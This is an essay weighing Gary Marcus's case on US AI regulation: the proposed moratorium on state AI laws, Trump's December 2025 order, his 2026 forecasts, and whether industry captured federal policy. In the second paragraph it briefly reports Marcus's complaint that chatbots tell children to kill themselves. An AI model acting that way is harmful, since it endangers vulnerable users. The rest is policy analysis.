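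A bipartisan group of 260 state lawmakers made the same case on 3 June, when they wrote to Congress to oppose the freeze, according to National Law Review's *State Lawmakers Oppose Proposed 10 Year Freeze on AI Laws + Regulations* (2025). The question was less settled than the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the provision four weeks later suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail, and in December he stood beside Trump as he signed the order against state AI laws.

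Lee (2025) reported in *A White House Power Grab on AI Would Be a Huge Mistake* that the idea returned in November, when the White House pressed Congress to put the moratorium in the annual defence bill. Trump had an executive order ready in case that failed. Marcus responded in a post titled *Mayday*, accusing the White House of trying to go around Congress and crush states' rights. He urged readers to call their representatives and complained that even bakeries have regulations, while chatbots that tell children to kill themselves don't.

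### One national standard

The letter named Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer as its opponents. They had argued in *Lawfare* that a growing patchwork of state policies could undermine American innovation just as competition with China was intensifying. The strongest version of their case is that a company usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for people who have no vote there. A large company can afford lawyers for 50 sets of rules, but a start-up may not be able to. If two states make contradictory demands, no company can satisfy both with one product. Marcus had made much the same complaint to the Senate in 2023.

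The letter gave three replies. It argued that neither the United States nor China would win the AI race, because both were building similar models from similar data with similar methods. It described the cost of regulation as modest, "trivial for trillion dollar companies". It also pointed out that China has more national AI regulation than the United States and has been catching up regardless. The reply about cost is the weakest of the three. The letter faulted Frazier and Thierer for not estimating the costs of regulation but didn't estimate them either, and what is trivial for a trillion-dollar company may not be for a small one. A year later, Marcus's *Fortune* article made the same point about small companies in objecting to mandatory approval.

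The second reply was that Frazier and Thierer offered a false choice, because there was no coherent federal law to replace the patchwork. If Washington wanted to pass a comprehensive law with teeth, the letter said, "more power to them". Marcus argued again in November that calling for a federal standard in place of state standards makes sense only if a sensible federal standard exists. His campaign is also consistent with what he told the Senate, since he would prefer a strong national regulator to 50 state ones but would rather have the state regulators than none.

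Congress has sometimes displaced state rules without replacing them. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating fares and routes while the federal government was giving up its own control of them. But the federal government kept regulating airline safety, and it has no comparable safety regime for AI. The precedent supports letting companies set prices without state interference, but it offers very little support for a ban on state safety rules.

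The third reply was that Frazier and Thierer had ignored states' rights, and that whichever party held Washington could use the precedent. Republicans have made this argument too. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI bill that a House committee had passed unanimously, according to The Next Web (2026). The bill would have protected employees who report safety concerns. Its sponsor, a Republican, answered that defending states' rights was especially important when his own party was in power. The White House offered no changes that would have made the bill acceptable, and the bill died in the Senate.

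### What the December 2025 order has done

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. It relied on lawsuits against state AI laws and conditions on federal grants (Axios, *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*, 2025). The Justice Department set up a task force for the lawsuits in January. In *Why Trump's AI EO Will be DOA in Court*, Sylvain (2025) expected the order to fail in court, but the courts have not yet settled the question. In September a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban while xAI's case continued, mainly because the company had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed. The company's claim rests on free speech, so the case may never test whether federal power over commerce overrides state AI laws.

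In March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in a four-page framework, to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*. The order could not do either. The framework covered children's safety but gave little detail and left Congress to write the standard, so Marcus's condition remains unmet.

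The administration's intentions justified Marcus's alarm in November, but he has so far been too gloomy about what would happen to the states. Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The Utah bill suggests that private pressure on Republican legislators may achieve more than the order. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections, though the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

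### The Politico forecast

In January 2026 Politico published 15 scenarios that could "stun the world" that year. In one of them, Marcus predicted that by the end of 2026 Trump would "have begun to distance himself" from his pro-industry AI policies. As quoted in Raw Story's *This 'utter failure' from Trump could 'stun the world' in 2026*, he expected a growing backlash against data centres, energy prices and AI companies, and thought AI stocks might tank. He also predicted that generative AI would start to look like a fad and that Trump would "bolt for the door".

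Politico had asked for surprises, and in *The (possibly) coming AI backlash and information warfare* Marcus introduced his entry as one of several unlikely scenarios that could still come true. He was more cautious in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, writing only that Trump "may eventually" distance himself and that AI would be an election issue for the first time in the midterms.

Marcus was right about the backlash. *Trump keeps embracing data centers even as they become toxic* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026) reported that by August candidates of both parties were using data centres against their opponents, and that the Senate Republicans' campaign arm had warned that the party could lose a seat because of anger over them. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes the midterm results as a "blue tidal wave", though the size of the Democrats' win doesn't show how many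 votes AI changed. Stocks also fell, and on 6 November Marcus (2026) put the previous day's market loss at $2.5 trillion.

Marcus's prediction that generative AI would prove a fad was wrong. By June, federal officials were treating a generative model's hacking ability as a national security matter, and useless products rarely cause that kind of concern. It is too early to judge his claim that Stargate and the other giant infrastructure projects would look like unprofitable mistakes, since projects of that size take years to pay off or fail.

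Marcus's main prediction, about Trump himself, had not come true by early December. The June order was a step towards oversight, and Trump has conceded that data centre companies should cover the higher electricity costs they cause. But he kept promoting the industry. In August he said that as a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a data centre. In September he described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reported that he also called himself the "Hoax Buster" on warnings about AI.

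Marcus had assumed that a backlash against AI would make Trump want to distance himself from it. On 18 September, in *The real reason Trump is standing behind AI*, he cited a *New York Times* report that Trump was playing down fears about AI for economic reasons. If that report is right, a weak market could make Trump defend the industry more strongly. After the elections, the administration still wanted light regulation, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, warned that any AI bill from the new Congress would have to survive a presidential veto.

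## Did industry capture AI policy in Washington?

Marcus puts much of the blame for Washington's lack of binding rules on the AI industry's influence, a charge he first made under Biden. Four weeks after his Senate testimony, he wrote in *Controlling AI* (Marcus, 2023) that he was "really, really worried" about regulatory capture, which he described as governments making rules that entrench the incumbents while doing too little for humanity.

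At that point he feared bad rules, but by the following spring he was complaining that there were hardly any. Scholars call both problems "capture". Showing the first requires identifying a rule that keeps rivals out, while showing the second requires evidence that the public would have been better off with a rule that is missing.

### The argument and its cases

Marcus set out most of the argument in April 2024, in *We can’t trust the fox to guard the henhouse*, just after he finished *Taming Silicon Valley*. It has five parts:

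1. Chief executives get privileged access. In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and, briefly, Biden met the heads of tech companies at the White House. In September 2023 Senator Schumer held a forum on AI with tech executives and closed it to the public. Marcus thought both events treated the executives as rock stars, who would then "call the shots".
2. Independent scientists are mostly absent. The only one Marcus recognised at Schumer's forum was Deb Raji, a doctoral student at Berkeley. Schumer had invited nobody, he wrote, who had spent decades researching the technical side of AI.
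3. Lobbyists often co-opt Washington.
4. Officials hope for jobs in the industry. A well-connected friend told Marcus that everyone who wanted to leave Washington after the 2024 election wanted to go to an AI company.
5. Officials believe exaggerated claims. In an excerpt from the book, *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (2024), Marcus wrote that companies oversell what AI can do and earn, play down its harms, and often take in government leaders.

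Marcus called the federal AI safety board of April 2024 "regulatory capture all over again". Its members largely overlapped with Schumer's guests and included many of the same chief executives, though the board also added one scientist he respected, Fei-Fei Li. Its role was advisory, so its membership is better evidence of whom officials listened to than of what they decided.

The evidence for the fourth part is thin, since it comes from one unnamed friend. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) give a more specific example in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. A policy expert they interviewed recalled that Schumer's top aide had become a public policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that Microsoft gained anything from its second seat.

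Marcus also wrote in his April 2024 post that the White House "did everything in its power" with Biden's executive order, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry had captured the White House. He had a stronger complaint against Schumer, who decided which bills reached the Senate floor, had held about nine closed meetings on AI, and, to Marcus's knowledge, had not brought a single AI bill to a vote.

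Under Trump, Marcus blamed specific people for the government's lack of preparation. On 26 June 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote on X that the government seemed out of its depth because Marc Andreessen and David Sacks had "steered them wrong before" and left it "utterly unprepared". Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Marcus was endorsing a post by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thought it foolish to blame the month's chaos on safety activists when they had been asking for clear rules for years.

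### Influence and capture

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. It isn't capture if Congress fails to act because the two parties can't agree, however bad the result, or if a company talks an official into a good rule. Officials need some contact with industry, because the companies know things about their models that nobody else does.

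Marcus's cases from 2023 and 2024 show that the companies had access to policymakers, and probably influence over them. To prove capture, he also has to show that the public needed the rules he wanted and that the companies are the reason it didn't get them. People disagree even about which rules the public needs. When Wei and colleagues asked the experts they interviewed what AI regulation should achieve, they got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

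There is little doubt that the lobbying was extensive. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. Eight large tech companies spent $36 million on lobbying in 2025 before the Action Plan, according to figures from the nonprofit Issue One relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta alone spent $13.8 million and hired 86 lobbyists. These companies also lobby on taxes, antitrust and many other issues, so only part of that money concerned AI.

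### Two studies of capture

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, but to no one who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each expert looked at a table of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, control of information in 9, and the social or intellectual status of industry figures in 7.

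These results support several parts of Marcus's argument. The experts worried mainly about weak or absent rules, as he did by 2024, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One described elected officials who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". But most of the experts did not think US policy was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it was. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews predate Trump's return to office.

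Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much closer to Marcus in tone and call capture an emergency. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture from earlier research, news reports and ten months of weekly expert meetings, then looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. The most common justifications for capture were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of the articles) and that it is red tape (15%).

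The total depends heavily on the choice of articles and on what was counted. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had chosen for being about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. The list of mechanisms includes disregarding existing laws, hyping technology and "playing victim", so a company that breaks copyright law adds to the count even if it has not influenced a regulator. Two people labelled each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion.

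Neither method can show that industry influence caused a policy, and both research teams say so. Wei and colleagues recorded what informed people believed, and Birhane and colleagues counted what journalists had reported. To show cause, researchers would need some idea of what officials would have done without the companies, for instance from comparing drafts of a policy before and after a company objected to it.

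### What companies asked for and what the Action Plan gave them

The White House invited comments before writing the Action Plan and published 10,068 of them, so the plan can be roughly compared with what commenters wanted. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 closely and sorted the full set with a language model. They found that industry broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation, but was "far from monolithic". The leading AI labs, internet platforms and venture capital firms mostly pushed for speed, older business-technology companies talked more about responsible AI, and Anthropic was unusual in stressing safety. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted similar differences when the comment period closed.

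The main requests fared as follows:

- OpenAI and Google wanted federal policy to override state AI laws, according to TechTarget. The plan's measure on funding for states fell well short of that.
- Both companies wanted to be able to train models on copyrighted material, as Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption* reported. The plan did not mention copyright.
- Google argued that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. The plan gave developers no general protection from liability, but it ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to make sure their theories of liability did not "unduly burden AI innovation".
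- Anthropic asked for better tests of powerful models and for the survival of the government's AI Safety Institute, according to Tech Brew (2025). The company largely got both.
- OpenAI recommended tight controls on chip exports to China, Engadget reported, and the plan promised stricter enforcement.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with comments from 755 organisations and found three common requests missing: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about copyright infringement. The plan also gave high priority to keeping "woke AI" out of government, a goal that few organisations had raised and that came from the administration's own politics.

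Georgetown Law went too far in calling the plan's silence on copyright a surprising snub to the industry. The plan was advisory and couldn't change copyright law, courts were already hearing the question, and companies could go on training in the meantime. Trump also said in his speech launching the plan that copyright enforcement shouldn't go so far as to inhibit innovation, according to IAPP. Still, OpenAI had told the government that applying fair use, the doctrine that allows some unlicensed use of copyrighted work, was "a matter of national security", and Georgetown Law suggested that Hollywood's lobbying might have offset that of the AI companies.

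Before the White House published the plan, a coalition of more than 90 groups declared that "Big Tech interests" had written it, according to the AI Now Institute's announcement. One organiser told Fortune (2025) that the coalition expected the plan to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth". The companies got the general direction they wanted, but two of their most valuable requests, on state laws and copyright, went mostly or wholly unmet. Even if the plan had matched every request, that wouldn't prove capture, since an administration that already disliked regulation might have written much the same plan without them.

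### Two rival explanations

Some investors agree with Marcus that big companies manipulate Washington, but think they do it through safety rules. At a conference in September 2023, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley had the audience shout, "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" His main example, recounted in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023), was Tropos Networks, a start-up backed by his firm that wanted to help cities offer free wireless internet. By Gurley's account, Verizon and Comcast then used lobbyists to push protective bills through the Pennsylvania legislature. He suspected leading AI companies of doing something similar when they warned officials about open-source models, which he saw as the biggest threat to those companies.

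Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, applied the idea to Biden's order in Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. He counted 29 senior federal officials with some role in overseeing AI and argued that only the largest companies could deal with so many. He also guessed that people who had testified to Congress supplied the order's computing thresholds, knowing these wouldn't hinder their own plans.

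Economists have long taken this account seriously, and Marcus's 2023 definition of capture is close to it. But it fits Biden's order poorly, because the interim reporting rule applied only to models trained with enormous computing power, so most start-ups had nothing to report. It also doesn't fit 2025 well, when OpenAI and Google were asking for fewer rules. It would be a better objection to the licensing that Altman and Marcus proposed to the Senate. Gurley and Andreessen also have a financial interest, as Mollman points out, because venture capitalists profit when the start-ups they fund can challenge the leading companies.

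Another explanation is that officials believed what they said. Fortune quotes Sacks arguing that trying to stop technology is "like ordering the tides to stop", and that "if we don't do it, somebody else will". Trump has given the lead over China as his reason for resisting rules. Nothing suggests that either was pretending, but sincere officials can still be influenced by industry. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study said that companies regularly told policymakers the United States must avoid regulation to win an AI race with China. It is very hard to tell from outside whether an official who sincerely repeats that argument reached it alone or heard it from a lobbyist.

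### The events of 2026

The best evidence of industry influence is a reported phone call to Trump. On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on voluntary pre-release review the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks, by then a former adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. One official said that Sacks "derailed it". He reportedly told Trump that some in the industry worried voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow American companies down.

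Unlike the two studies, this account includes a draft, an intervention and a changed decision. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked the president for mandatory testing without success, so access seems to have mattered more than support from his own movement. But the account relies on unnamed sources, and one of them gave a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". The effect was also modest, since Trump signed the order twelve days later with a shorter review window.

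Sacks had left earlier in the year to join the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). His call shows that an adviser can keep his influence after leaving the job. Still, his departure coincided with a shift in policy. By June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who reportedly took the risks of frontier models seriously, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had become more important. But Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was still pressing Sacks's case for preemption.

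Marcus's claim that Sacks and Andreessen left the government unprepared is partly right. The administration had no settled procedure when a dangerous model arrived, and Sacks helped delay a modest one. But Axios describes Sacks as a key architect of Trump's AI agenda, which included the Action Plan's programme for testing frontier models. Congress had not passed a review law under Biden either. Two weeks before blaming the deregulators, Marcus had blamed Anthropic for exaggerating the danger. Both charges can be true, because an unprepared government is more likely to panic when someone alarms it.

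Federal action against Anthropic counts against the claim that the industry as a whole runs AI policy. A government captured by AI companies would be unlikely to have imposed export controls that led one of the biggest to shut off its best models. The episode does show that companies have access to officials, because Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent. Axios calls the result a "shadow AI policy", made through interventions in particular companies without clear rules. Such a policy depends heavily on which companies officials listen to, and a company that benefits one month can suffer the next.

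The industry also tried to influence who would hold office. Birhane and colleagues describe a super PAC, a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Its backers, who included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. In November 2026 Transformer judged, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly in the midterms and pro-safety groups had done well, but that the issue of AI had decided few votes outside some local contests. The results suggest that politicians can defy the industry and survive, but they don't show how many had kept quiet beforehand for fear of its money.

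The cancelled signing comes closest to meeting Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, if one accepts that the public would have been safer with the original order. The evidence shows that industry heavily influenced federal AI policy as a whole, but it does not prove capture.

### Were officials sold exaggerated claims?

Marcus's claim that officials fell for hype has aged worse than the rest of his argument. In the 2024 excerpt, he mocked the warning that China might get to GPT-5 first, arguing that GPT-5 probably wouldn't change the world. He described driverless cars as still at the prototype stage and doubted that generative AI companies would ever earn enough to justify their valuations.

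He may have been right about GPT-5, but AI kept improving after it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in September 2026, up from about 5% for the best model in July 2025. Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week by November, *Fortune* reported, although the company had paused its freeway trips. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Marcus could still be right about the valuations, because revenue isn't profit.

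Todd also scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while the public and professional forecasters had expected far too little. Over that period, an official who believed the chief executives would have been closer to the truth than one who believed the sceptics. Some of the promises Marcus listed did fail, such as Elon Musk's fleet of Tesla robotaxis by 2020, but the premise doesn't hold as a general account of how Washington went wrong.

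The capture argument requires that companies exaggerated the cost of regulation, not that they misled officials about their technology. A company can be truthful about its technology while misleading officials about regulation, and more capable models make it more important who writes the rules. Marcus accused companies of exaggerating the cost in the same excerpt, where he approvingly quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who dismissed as "sheer drivel" the claim that only trillion-dollar corporations could comply with regulations. Marcus weakened this charge in his *Fortune* article of May 2026, where he objected to mandatory approval partly because of its cost.
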